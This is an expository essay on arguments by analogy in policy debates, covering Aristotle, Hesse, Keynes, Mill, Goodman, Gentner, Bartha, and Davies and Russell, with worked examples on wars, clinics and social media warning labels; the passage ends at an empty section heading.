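# Reasoning by analogy in policy debates: when a parallel between two events holds and when it collapses

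## What an argument from a parallel case claims

An argument from a parallel case, which logicians call an argument by analogy, uses what is known about one event or policy to draw a conclusion about another that resembles it. Such arguments are common in policy debates, as when a legislator defends a new drug law by pointing to Portugal, or a critic of taxation calls it theft. The familiar event or policy is the *source case*, and the one in dispute is the *target case*. The *projected feature* is what the speaker knows about the source case and infers about the target case.

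The philosopher Paul Bartha gives the basic form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). With S for the source case, T for the target case and Q for the projected feature, it runs:

1. S and T are alike in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature Q.
3. So T has, or will have, Q or something like it.

The premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A speaker can be right about every fact of S and every similarity between S and T, and still be wrong about T. Good and bad analogies can share this form, so a listener who recognises it knows what to check but not whether the analogy holds.

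Political scientists define historical analogies more narrowly. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong, who studied how American leaders reasoned about Vietnam, defines a historical analogy as an inference that events at different times that are alike in one respect may also be alike in another. By that definition, "another Munich" is an analogy only when the speaker infers something from it, not when it is only an insult. The inference is that a further similarity is possible, not certain, and speakers can easily drop that qualification.

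### Aristotle's example

In the fourth century BC Aristotle, in *Prior Analytics*, gave an example that is still about as simple as they come. Suppose someone wants to show that Athens should not fight Thebes, the city across its northern border. Thebes had fought neighbours of its own, the Phocians, and that war "did not turn out well for the Thebans". Athens and Thebes are neighbours too. So a war against Thebes would be an evil for Athens. Aristotle ran the argument through a general statement, that fighting neighbours is an evil, and took the Phocian war as evidence for it. (Philosophers still dispute whether every parallel conceals a general rule of this kind.)

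Thebes appears in both cases, which can confuse readers. The Thebans attack in the source case and are attacked in the target case, so the Thebans of the first war correspond to the Athenians of the second. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The relation here is an attack on a neighbour. Thebes's part in both wars adds nothing to the argument as Aristotle gives it.

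Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set out analogies in a table with one column for each case. The table below does this for the Theban argument. Its first and last rows come from Aristotle, and the others come from the history of the Third Sacred War (356–346 BC), which is probably the war he meant.

| | Source case: Thebes fights Phocis | Target case: Athens fights Thebes |
|---|---|---|
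| Positive analogy | A Greek state makes war on a neighbour | A Greek state makes war on a neighbour |
| Negative analogy | The enemy holds Delphi and pays mercenaries out of the temple treasure | The enemy has no temple treasure to spend |
| Negative analogy | The attacker's main strength is its army | The attacker's main strength is its fleet |
| Neutral analogy | The attacker gets help from an outside power, Philip of Macedon | Not known |
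| Projected feature | The war is an evil for the attacker | The war would be an evil for the attacker |

The labels on the left of the table come from *A Treatise on Probability*, by the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921). Keynes defined the *positive analogy* between two things as everything true of both, and the *negative analogy* as everything true of one and false of the other. He also distinguished the known analogy from the total analogy, which is what complete knowledge would reveal. A speaker only ever has the known analogy, so much of the risk in drawing a parallel comes from what the speaker doesn't know about the two things.

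The *neutral analogy* is the set of features of the source case that nobody has yet checked in the target case. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, and physicists could hope that its other features would carry over to larger atoms. When they tried the model on atoms with more than one electron, those features did not hold and became part of the negative analogy.

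The neutral row lists what an Athenian would still have to find out, such as whether a war with Thebes would need a foreign ally and what that ally would want afterwards. After Philip helped the Thebans against the Phocians, he wanted to march through their land into Attica. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* preserves an argument that someone put to them at the time: they would have promised Philip passage if he had asked before helping them, so they could hardly refuse now. The projected feature is strictly a neutral item too, since nobody yet knows whether the target case will have it, but it has its own row because it is the feature the argument is about.

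Norton's *Analogy* (2011) quotes Hesse as writing that the horizontal relations in her table concern "identity and difference", while the vertical ones are in most cases causal. Here, the horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the two wars. The vertical relations in the left-hand column would explain why the war with Phocis went badly, but Aristotle doesn't give an explanation.

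The Theban war against Phocis may have gone badly for any of several reasons. One is that a neighbour can burn the attacker's farms and will still be there after the peace. If that was the trouble, Athens should expect it too, because Attica and Theban territory share a border. Or perhaps the war went badly because the treasure at Delphi let a small enemy keep fighting for ten years. In that case the trouble had little to do with neighbours, and the Phocian war is poor evidence about a war with Thebes. Bartha calls the link between the known similarities and the projected feature the *prior association*, and a difference that breaks the link in the target case a *critical difference*. Whether the fleet is a critical difference depends on which explanation of the Theban failure is right.

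### Predicting an outcome and demanding equal treatment

The word "evil" could cover two different arguments. Aristotle's reason is that the Phocian war turned out badly, so the conclusion is best read as a forecast that this war will turn out badly too. But someone could use the same two wars to argue that Thebes wronged the Phocians by attacking them, and that Athens would likewise be doing wrong. If historians discovered that Thebes had benefited from the war, the forecast would lose its support, but the moral argument would be unaffected.

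A *predictive parallel* is an argument that what happened in one case will happen in another. A *parity argument* is an argument that two cases deserve the same judgement or the same treatment. *The pragma-dialectical view of comparison argumentation* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2020) calls the first a descriptive comparison and the second a normative comparison, and gives each its own test.

Their predictive example is that camera surveillance works in the London underground, so it will work in the Amsterdam metro. A prediction like this always rests on a causal claim, here that cameras make passengers safer, and a similarity counts if it bears on that claim. It may well matter that both cities are large, but it doesn't matter that both are capitals.

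Van Eemeren and Garssen's parity example is the claim that the administrators should get a raise because the salespeople got one. This claim is not causal, and the relevant facts are those that bear on whether a raise is appropriate, such as how productive each group is and how long it has waited since its last raise. Van Eemeren and Garssen add a question that never arises for predictions, which is whether there is some special reason not to be consistent in this case. They imagine canteen staff demanding the raise that the firm gave to the designers of its most successful product. The illustration is slightly odd because the designers' success looks like an ordinary relevant difference between the two groups, so the firm could refuse the canteen staff and still be consistent.

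The same paper includes a clearer example from a real case. In 2018 Emile Ratelband, a Dutch celebrity aged 69, asked a court to change his date of birth so that he would legally be 49. His lawyer argued that Dutch law lets people change their registered name and gender, and that age is just as much a part of identity. The court refused because the law attaches rights and duties to age, such as voting and compulsory schooling. The dispute was over whether age belongs in the same class as name and gender for this purpose, and settling it required no forecast.

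Parity arguments can start from a case that never happened. Walton and Hyra (2018), in *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts*, credit this point to the philosopher Trudy Govier and illustrate it with Judith Jarvis Thomson's violinist. Someone wakes up to find that a stranger, a great violinist, will die unless he can use that person's kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that anyone who thinks the person may walk away should also accept that a woman pregnant through rape may end the pregnancy. Her argument does not require the violinist to exist. By contrast, an imaginary underground with cameras would provide no evidence about Amsterdam.

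Public statements often combine predictive and parity arguments. In June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, used an opinion piece (The New York Times, 2024) to ask Congress to require warning labels on social media. *U.S. Surgeon General wants Congress to put warning labels on social media* (Chapman, 2024) reports that he cited tobacco studies, which show that labels "can increase awareness and change behavior". This is a predictive parallel from cigarette packets to apps. Murthy also made a parity argument. He recalled that lawmakers had demanded seatbelts and airbags, and that the aviation regulator had grounded about 170 planes after a door plug came off a single Boeing. He asked why the country had failed to respond to social media, whose harms he called "no less urgent or widespread" than those of unsafe cars, planes or food.

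The parallel could hold for the harm but not for the remedy, or the other way round. Social media might harm children as badly as unsafe cars do, yet a label on a phone screen might not change anyone's behaviour. Or labels might work, but the harm might be too small to justify them.

*Surgeon General's Misleading Claims Should Come With Own Warning Label* (2024), a reply from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, mixes the two kinds in the same way. It makes a rival prediction by likening the proposed labels to the cookie banners that web users ignore. It also objects that labelling a whole platform would be like labelling convenience stores because they sell alcohol and tobacco, instead of labelling the bottles and packets.

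The comparison with a store is fair if the harm comes from particular posts, some of which X and Instagram already label with warnings. It is much weaker if the harm comes from autoplay, infinite scroll and push notifications, which Murthy also wanted to restrict, because these are features of the platform itself and a store has nothing like them. Settling the disagreement requires evidence about where the harm from social media arises.

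### Worth taking seriously, or probable

People also use parallels without trying to prove anything. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* distinguishes didactic uses, which explain something complicated through a simple image, from heuristic uses, which suggest a possibility, and argumentative uses, which justify a belief. An Athenian who describes the Phocian war to help younger citizens picture a long border war is using the parallel didactically. Another, with Philip in mind, might ask which outsider would profit if Athens and Thebes wore each other down. This is a heuristic use, and the question is useful even if no outsider would profit. Only a speaker who says that a war with Thebes will go badly *because* the Phocian war did has to explain to the assembly how the two are linked.

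In practice these uses overlap. Walton and Hyra, following the theorist Lilian Bermejo-Luque, note that an analogy can be logically faulty and still effective. A vivid explanation can win an audience over without any argument for the conclusion. Suggestions can also shape what people investigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes nineteenth-century physicists who thought of atoms as something like tuning forks and searched the lines in light spectra for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. The analogy guided their search for years, until quantum theory explained the lines in an entirely different way.

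A speaker who uses an analogy to justify a conclusion may be claiming either that the conclusion is *worth taking seriously*, meaning that it has passed a first screening and deserves investigation, or that it is *probable* to some degree. Bartha treats these as separate senses of "plausible" and advises keeping them apart, because there is no reliable way to translate one into the other. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve respects in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he reasoned that it might also attract lightning. He used the word "probable", but he asked for a test: "Let the experiment be made."

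Confusion between the two senses may explain some old disagreements. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had inhabitants. The logician Susan Stebbing found this suggestive because Reid's claim was so modest. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about what life requires. Stebbing may have been asking whether the idea was worth investigating, and Mill how likely it was. If so, both could be right.

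Franklin could wait for the experiment, but a government deciding on a war cannot hold a trial one first. This makes it tempting to treat a parallel that justifies an inquiry as if it justified a decision. One unhappy war against the Phocians gives Athens good reason to ask about foreign allies before it votes, but not enough evidence to estimate the probability of another bad outcome. A merely plausible danger is sometimes enough to act on, because the precaution is easy and the harm would be enormous, but then much of the argument depends on the size of the harm, and the speaker should say so.

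A conclusion drawn from a parallel case also becomes less probable as it takes in more. Keynes made this point with David Hume's example of eggs. Hume expected eggs that look alike to taste alike, but he would have had weaker grounds for expecting them to be equally nourishing as well. An Athenian who says that a war with Thebes will do more harm than good is making the safer kind of claim. The speaker claims much more on the same evidence by adding that the war will last ten years and end with a Macedonian army in central Greece, even though both things happened in the war between Thebes and Phocis.

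## Why counting similarities does not show that a parallel holds

The obvious way to judge a parallel is to list the similarities and differences between the two cases and see which list is longer. Introductory logic courses teach something close to this. In *Evaluation of Analogical Arguments*, Eldred (2024) imagines a student who has taken four philosophy courses, got an A in each, and signed up for a fifth. The prediction that she will get another A is stronger if all five courses are about religion, and weaker if the first four were about the mind and the new one is about ancient Greece.

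The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects eight guidelines for judging analogies. More similarities make an analogy stronger, while more differences or more ignorance about either case make it weaker. A modest conclusion is easier to support than a bold one. Causal analogies are stronger than non-causal ones, and structural analogies are stronger than superficial ones. Several source cases that support the same conclusion are better than one. Finally, the similarities and differences have to be relevant to the conclusion. Whether an analogy holds depends almost entirely on this last guideline, but it gives no method for telling what is relevant.

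### Hume, Mill and Harrod's urn

The idea that evidence shrinks in step with similarity goes back at least to David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). Philo, the dialogue's sceptic, attacks the argument that the universe resembles a machine and so must have had a designer. With each departure from similarity, he says, "you diminish proportionably the evidence". Seeing blood circulate in frogs and fishes gives us good reason to presume that it circulates in humans. The likeness is much weaker if we go on to infer that sap circulates in plants, and Philo reports that the people who drew this conclusion were wrong.

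In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill judged arguments from analogy by weighing the known agreements between two things against their known differences, and he expressed the result as a probability. If B shares nine of A's ten known properties, his rule gives a 0.9 chance that B has some further property of A. He applied the rule only when people already knew a good deal about both things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is why he was willing to apply it to newly discovered plants and animals but not to the planets in Reid's example.

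In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod gave an argument that would justify such a number. Each feature of the source case is like a ball in a very large urn, white if the target case shares the feature and black if it doesn't. The known features are a handful of balls drawn at random. If nine out of ten are white, then most of the balls in the urn are probably white, because an urn with equal numbers of each colour would yield nine or more white balls in ten draws only about once in 93 tries. The projected feature is another ball from the same urn, so it is probably white too.

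The argument would work if an event came with a fixed number of separate features, and if nobody had interfered with the draw.

### How the count goes wrong

Suppose the Athenian assembly applies Mill's rule to Aristotle's two Theban wars. Two speakers agree on the facts but write them down differently.

| | Speaker against the war | Speaker for the war |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the Phocian war that the new war would share | The attacker is a Greek state; the enemy is a Greek state; the two share a border; the enemy can raid the attacker's farms by land | A Greek state makes war on a neighbour |
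| Features of the Phocian war that the new war would lack | The particular balance of money and arms | The enemy holds Delphi; the enemy controls a temple treasure; the treasure pays for mercenaries; the attacker's main strength is its army |
| Share of features in common | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Chance, by Mill's rule, that the new war will also be an evil | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Neither speaker has said anything false, and the two lists cover the same facts. The first speaker split the similarity into four points and merged the differences into one, and the second did the reverse. The same can happen with modern economic parallels. *Arguments VIII*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes the Great Depression by high unemployment, low wages and low national productivity. Someone comparing a later slump with the Depression could count these as three similarities, or as one, since a badly depressed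 economy is likely to have all three.

Counting every property two events share would not show that a parallel between them holds. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that any two things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two. He treated a property as membership of a class, where a class can be any collection of things. In a universe of *n* things, a class that contains two given things may include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2, so every pair belongs together to 2^(*n* − 2) classes. If the universe contains only three things, each pair shares two properties: belonging to the class of just those two, and belonging to the class of all three. By this count, the Phocian war has as much in common with any household object as with another war.

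People who compare wars count the properties they think important, not ones like these. But Goodman argued that importance changes with every shift of context and interest. At an airport check-in, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about their destination and owner. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. So people have to judge which properties matter before they count similarities, and that judgement largely determines the result.

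Psychologists had good reason to resist this conclusion because similarity plays a large part in their theories of memory and learning. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accepted that similarity is flexible but argued that it varies in systematic ways. In one experiment they cite, people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when the experimenter gave pets as the context. This is a fair answer to the charge that similarity is an empty notion, but it is less reassuring in a policy debate, where a speaker who sets the context can change how similar two events seem.

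Harrod's urn also requires a random draw, but in a debate, people who want a particular answer choose which features to compare. In December 2002 a US district judge ordered Microsoft to include Sun Microsystems' version of the Java software with Windows. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) quotes some of the online argument that followed. One writer asked whether every six-pack of Coke should have to include a can of Pepsi. Another answered that if Ford had a monopoly on cars, the law would not let it sell them with only Ford radios and tyres. The Coke comparison captures the oddity of making a company carry its rival's product but leaves out market power, which is the point of the Ford comparison. Either writer could have added a dozen accurate similarities without helping to settle whether a monopolist should be free to do what other companies do.

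Some similarities shouldn't count at all. Having all five of Alice's courses in the same building shouldn't make anyone more confident that she will get an A, but having the same professor for all five should. Eldred also describes a difference that strengthens the argument, in which Alice's boyfriend, a teaching assistant, takes over the fifth course.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a more extreme example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells. He compared the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "has the same length as" among line segments. The two relations have the same logical form. Each swan or segment matches itself. If one matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. Swans of the same colour are commonly found in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that line segments of the same length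 are likely to be found in groups too. A rule that gives some credit for every similarity would wrongly give this inference some support.

Mill would not have accepted the swan example, because he excluded any similarity known to be irrelevant to the conclusion. He also saw that one or two differences can outweigh a long list of similarities. The moon is solid and nearly round like the earth, and gets about the same heat and light from the sun. But it seemed to have no air or water, which animals on earth need. Anything living there would have to live by quite different means, so he thought the moon's other resemblances to the earth were reasons to doubt that it had inhabitants. This reasoning is good, but it depends on knowing what life requires and makes no use of his proportional rule.

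Counting similarities is most useful where features tend to occur together, as they do in living species, which may be why Mill accepted it for the new plant. It can also help when nobody knows the causes. Franklin's twelve resemblances were a reasonable basis for his experiment on lightning. Counting source cases is sounder than counting features. Twelve As are better evidence about Alice than four, and As in logic, ethics and ancient philosophy are better evidence than As in one subject, because they make it less likely that her success depended on the topic. But wars and reforms are not members of a species, and a speaker who cites a single famous precedent has only one case to count.

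### Matching relations instead of features

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, rejected counting similarities as a way to judge an analogy. She started from how people understand the statement that a battery is like a reservoir. They take it to mean that both store energy and release it to power something else, and learning whether the two are similar in shape doesn't change how good they find the comparison. Likewise, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although by most accounts 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

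Her theory separates *attributes*, which describe one thing ("the sun is yellow"), from *relations*, which hold between two or more things ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Interpreting an analogy then takes four steps, which Gentner illustrates with the comparison between an atom and the solar system:

1. Pair up the objects. The nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet.
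2. Discard the attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
3. Try to carry over the relations. The electron revolves around the nucleus.
4. Where there are too many relations, keep those that belong to a connected system.

The last step is the *systematicity principle*, which favors relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, the sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the first relation carries over to the atom. Mass, attraction, distance and orbit all constrain one another. If the attraction weakened, the planet would move further out, and if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would circle it. Temperature is not part of this system. Such a system is connected by relations between relations, above all by one fact causing another. Gentner calls these higher-order relations. Her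 group's matching program ranks a deep, connected system above a shallow one even when the two contain equal numbers of matches (Gentner and Kurtz, 2006).

The match can also yield a new conclusion. Gentner and Smith describe a comparison that researchers at MIT used to explain carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The atmosphere corresponds to a bathtub, emissions to water from the tap, and the removal of carbon dioxide to water going down the drain. The level in a bathtub falls only when more water drains out than flows in, so the amount of carbon dioxide in the air will fall only when removal exceeds emissions. A cut that leaves emissions above removal will slow the rise without reversing it. Nobody infers that bubble bath would improve the atmosphere, because bubble bath has no connection to the flows. The match also draws attention to a difference that matters for policy. A bathtub responds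 quickly to a turn of the tap, whereas the atmosphere takes several decades to respond to a change in emissions.

In Aristotle's example, structure-mapping makes the two speakers' lists irrelevant. Suppose the shared border let the Phocians raid Theban farms, and the raids made the war an evil for Thebes. This whole chain of causes carries over to Athens, whether the border counts as one feature or four.

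But someone has to include the chain in the description first. A speaker who thinks the treasure at Delphi kept the war going will describe a different structure and get a different match. Early versions of the computer program had the same weakness, because researchers wrote both descriptions by hand. Later versions can build them from ordinary text, which helps, but in a policy dispute whoever wrote the text is likely to have a view.

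The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard kept the structural matching in their multiconstraint theory, but added meaning (how alike people already think the paired items are) and purpose. Holyoak had earlier defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal" (quoted in Gentner's *Analogy*). In the theory, structure, meaning and purpose all influence the match, but none is a fixed rule. Holyoak and Thagard's program gives every possible pairing a starting score for meaning and purpose, then repeatedly adjusts the scores according to how well the pairings fit together, until one overall match emerges.

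An example from Goodman shows why purpose matters. Two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The first two look more alike, but the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye. To a thirsty person, the first and third are more alike. Purpose is a less reliable guide in an assembly, where one citizen wants to find out whether the war will go badly and another wants to win the vote. The second citizen will also choose similarities to suit that purpose, and may pass over the ones that matter.

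### When the better match gives weaker support

A closer parallel can give weaker support for its conclusion. In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay noted that microbes had been found in frozen lakes in Antarctica and argued by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this comparison against the systematicity principle, which favors analogies with a closer structural match. Mars is freezing today but was warmer about 3.5 billion years ago. Present-day Mars is therefore the better structural match for Antarctica, because the cold and its effects carry over too. But cold is an obstacle to life, so the survival of microbes in Antarctica is a better reason to expect them on the warmer, ancient Mars, even though it matches Antarctica less closely.

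A difference between two cases can make a policy more likely to succeed. Suppose a reform succeeded in one country despite a hostile press. Among otherwise similar countries, it would have a better chance in one with a friendly press than in one with a hostile press, even though the second is a closer match to the original.

Achinstein's swan example is also evidence against using structure as the only test, because the logical form matches perfectly but the inference is worthless. In other cases, surface resemblance is much of the evidence. Ancient Moche pots from the Peruvian Andes have odd marks on their necks. Potters in Peru today use such marks to identify their own work when several of them share a kiln. Archaeologists have inferred, in considerable part because the marks look alike, that the ancient ones had a similar purpose.

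The psychologists Lee and Holyoak argued in 2008 that people process causal analogies differently from mathematical or visual ones, because causal knowledge lets them predict whether an outcome will occur. Others reply, according to Gentner's *Analogy*, that people use a single process, since they show the same pattern of inference with all three kinds. They may be right about how people think, but the Antarctic example would still stand, because it concerns how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

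Gentner may never have held the view that the Antarctic example refutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that a deeper match makes an inference more plausible. But in her 1983 paper, the rules only produce candidate conclusions, and whether these are plausible is "a separate matter". She compares the rules to grammar. A reader can understand "Man bites dog" without believing it, and a listener likewise has to work out what an analogy implies before deciding whether to accept it.

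On this more modest reading, a good match is still useful because it gives the listener a definite conclusion to test. According to Gentner's 2025 article, the parts of the two cases must correspond consistently, the conclusion must not contradict what people already know about the target case, and if the reasoner has a goal, the conclusion should bear on it. A forecast about a war can pass all of these tests and still be wrong, and as Gentner and Smith acknowledge, nobody can immediately check a prediction about a future event. But the Athenians can examine whether the features the Phocian war shares with the proposed one had anything to do with its going badly. Hesse and Bartha both built their tests of analogy around this connection between the shared features and the outcome.

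## The connection that has to hold in both cases

Hesse's 1966 example was close to Mill's. She asked whether the presence of people on the earth is a reason to expect them on the moon, which is also round but has no air. She concluded, in a passage Norton quotes in *The Material Theory of Induction*, that such an argument is strong if the shared features help to cause the outcome, and weak or invalid if the differences "tend causally to prevent" it.

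*Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) lists three requirements that Hesse set for a good analogy. The first is some observable similarity between the cases. The second, her *causal condition*, is that the shared features must be causally related, in the source case, to the feature projected onto the target, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. The third, her *no-essential-difference condition*, is that the target must not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. Hesse never defined "essential", but she seems to have meant closely connected by cause to the known similarities. In her example, physicists had modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. A fluid is conserved, so what leaves one place must turn up in another. Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable when physicists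 discovered that heat is not conserved.

Both conditions improve on counting, because they allow a parallel with a dozen similarities to have no force at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that both are also too strict. Franklin knew of no cause connecting his twelve resemblances between lightning and the electrical fluid with the pull of a metal point. He knew only that in the laboratory the thirteen properties went together. The causal condition would have thrown out his argument, although it was a good reason to try the experiment. (A correlation is still a weaker basis than a cause, since it is hard to guess which change of setting will break it.)

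The other condition is hard to apply because nobody can say which differences are essential until they know what the speaker wants to conclude. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The suggestion is reasonable, and true, even though flat and solid figures differ deeply. Similarly, the discovery that heat can turn into work invalidates only some of the conclusions drawn from the analogy between heat and fluids, because their laws of flow still share a mathematical form.

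### Bartha's test, step by step

Bartha kept Hesse's central idea and loosened both conditions. He calls his version the *articulation model*, because the speaker has to articulate the prior association before anyone can judge the parallel. The association may be a cause, but it may also be a proof, an explanation or a strong correlation. Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, pictures the test as a conversation between an enthusiastic advocate and a polite, moderately sceptical critic. It comes down to four steps:

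1. State the prior association, which is the link in the source case between the known similarities and the projected feature.
2. List the features of the source case that this link relies on. Bartha calls them *critical factors*.
3. Look for the counterpart of each critical factor in the target case.
4. Reject the parallel if any counterpart is known to be missing. Otherwise, provided at least one is known to be present, treat the conclusion as worth investigating.

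With rectangles, the link is a proof that the square has the largest area for a given perimeter. If the sides are *x* and *y* and half the perimeter is *c*, then *y* = *c* − *x* and the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). Its derivative, *c* − 2*x*, is zero when *x* = *c*/2, which makes the figure a square. The proof uses a formula for area, a fixed perimeter and a test for a maximum. Boxes have a formula for volume, a fixed surface area and a similar test for functions of two variables. Nothing the proof uses is known to lack a counterpart for boxes, so the third dimension is a harmless difference.

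In a policy example, the connection is a cause rather than a proof. Suppose a clinic in the invented town of Harwick starts texting patients the day before each appointment, and the share of missed appointments falls from 12 to 8 per cent. The council in Melby, also invented, wants to copy the scheme. The advocate says it worked in Harwick because most people who missed appointments had forgotten them, the message reached them in time, and they were able to come once reminded. These are the three critical factors. The table shows Melby as it is, followed by two versions of the town that each differ from it in one way.

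| | Harwick | Melby | Melby, ten times larger | Melby, with no bus to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people who miss appointments forgot them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The clinic has patients' current mobile numbers | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Patients who remember can get there | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Population | 40,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| Verdict on the parallel | | Worth investigating | Worth investigating | Reject |

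The larger Melby is less like Harwick, but the parallel still holds because the advocate's explanation doesn't depend on the size of the town. Losing the bus is also a single change, but it means the explanation no longer applies, because most of the people who now miss appointments remember them and have no way of getting there. Messages might still help, for instance by prompting these patients to cancel, but Harwick's figures came from people who had forgotten, so they are no longer a reason to expect the same fall in missed appointments in Melby.

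The size of the town would matter if the council wanted to predict the scheme's cost rather than attendance. If Harwick's scheme costs £20,000 a year and the telephone company charges by the message, a town with ten times as many patients should expect a larger bill.

The first step takes most of the work, and the procedure gives limited help with it. Bartha admits that his models for identifying critical factors are provisional and depend on context. If the clinic in Harwick also began opening in the evenings that month, and the evening hours brought people in, then the advocate's list is wrong, and Melby could match every item on it without seeing any improvement. Aristotle's example of the Theban war has the same difficulty, because the list depends on why that war went badly. A critic who accepts the advocate's explanation too quickly concedes most of the argument.

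### Hindering causes and unchecked features

A feature can strongly affect an outcome by hindering it, as cold does in the argument from Antarctic microbes to life on Mars. If a software fault in Harwick delayed a quarter of the messages until after the appointment, and Melby's system has no such fault, the difference makes success in Melby more likely. The target case therefore needs counterparts only for the features that helped produce the outcome.

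The target case may also have hindrances of its own. Say that fraudsters have spent the past year texting people in Melby in the clinic's name, and patients now delete anything that appears to come from it. All three critical factors could be present and the scheme would still fail. Nobody would find this problem by going through a list drawn up in Harwick, because Harwick never had it. Bartha's general principle does cover it, since it asks whether there is any compelling reason to deny that the link could extend to the target case. To apply that principle, though, someone has to study Melby in its own right. (The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's term *support factor*, for a condition that a policy needs in order to work, covers the mobile numbers and the bus.)

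Melby's telephone numbers raise a different problem, because nobody has checked them. Under Bartha's rule, a factor counts against a parallel only if it is known to be missing. An advocate who has confirmed one critical factor can therefore do better by not looking into the rest, because each further check on Melby gives the council another chance to discover something missing.

The rule is still reasonable if passing the test means only that the idea deserves investigation, since the unchecked factors can then be investigated. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine, hoping they would relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He conjectured that it might share morphine's narcotic effects as well. Nobody knew everything that makes a drug a painkiller, so he must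 have left many critical factors unchecked. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that the drug worked. If Schaumann's ignorance had ruled out the conjecture, there would have been no reason to run those tests. Giving the drug to hospital patients on the mouse evidence alone would still have been reckless.

### When a list of factors settles the outcome

Sometimes people know enough for a parallel to settle the matter. *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, by Davies and Russell, gives the example of two 1982 Ford Mustangs of the same model, with the same engine and in the same good condition. If one is worth about $3,500, the other probably is too, but if one is red, that is no reason to think the other is. Both inferences rest on the same similarities, but make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine a car's price and not its colour.

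Davies and Russell call this kind of background knowledge a *determination rule*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's notation it is

*Q* = *F*(*P*₁, …, *P*ₘ)

where *Q* is the outcome, *P*₁ to *P*ₘ are the factors, and *F* is some function that gives one outcome for each combination of factors. If two cases agree on every *P*, they must agree on *Q*. Given the rule, the inference is as certain as a proof. It does no harm to include an irrelevant factor in the list, but leaving out a relevant one can be fatal.

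The source case is still needed with this rule, because someone can know that these six factors fix the price without knowing the price. They have to look at the first car to find out. A person who already knew that all such Mustangs sell for $3,500 could price the second car without looking at the first. Davies (1988) gives a simpler example in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*. Either every car leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge is charged a toll, or none is. A driver who knows this needs to watch only one car to find out whether there is a toll.

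A determination rule also identifies which source case to use, and it may not be the one with the most similarities. Davies and Russell describe a program that has to infer the native language of Jack, a British man who is six feet tall. The program has records of Giuseppe, an Italian man of the same height, and Jill, a British woman who is five feet ten. Giuseppe shares more of the listed features with Jack, but the program contains the rule that nationality determines native language (with an exception for the Swiss). It therefore uses Jill's record and infers that Jack speaks English.

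Some policy questions do have rules like this, usually because a law sets them. In one of Davies and Russell's examples, a taxpayer has no deductions and earns all their income from a corporate employer, so their income determines their tax rate. They can learn that rate by asking another such taxpayer with the same income. But policy debates are about questions such as how the two will respond to a tax rise, and no law determines whether they will work less, move abroad or pay the higher rate.

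Davies concedes that nobody can write down a full rule without exceptions for outcomes this complicated. A reform's success might depend on the economy, the competence of officials and the public mood, and no two countries will match on all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, establishing such a rule is at least as hard as justifying the original parallel. A speaker who claims to have one usually still has to justify it.

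Davies offers a statistical substitute, which he calls *uniformity*. It measures how often things that match on one feature also match on another. Suppose someone on a desert island sees a green bird of an unfamiliar species and wants to know whether the next bird of that species will be green. The observer knows ten other species. In nine of them any two birds have the same colour, and in the tenth, a very numerous one, two birds match only half the time. Davies's measure takes the probability of a match within each species and averages over the species:

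*U* = (9 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.95

The calculation gives each species equal weight, though Davies would give more to those the observer knows best. If the observer instead averaged over pairs of birds, and nine pairs in ten came from the variable species, the answer would be 0.55. The equal-weight figure is the better guide because the new bird belongs to a new species. Similarly, a council that wants to know how far results carry over to a new town should average over towns, not patients, so that one enormous city does not dominate the average. Most policy debates, however, have only a few towns to average over, and often just one.

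### Does a shared fact have to come first?

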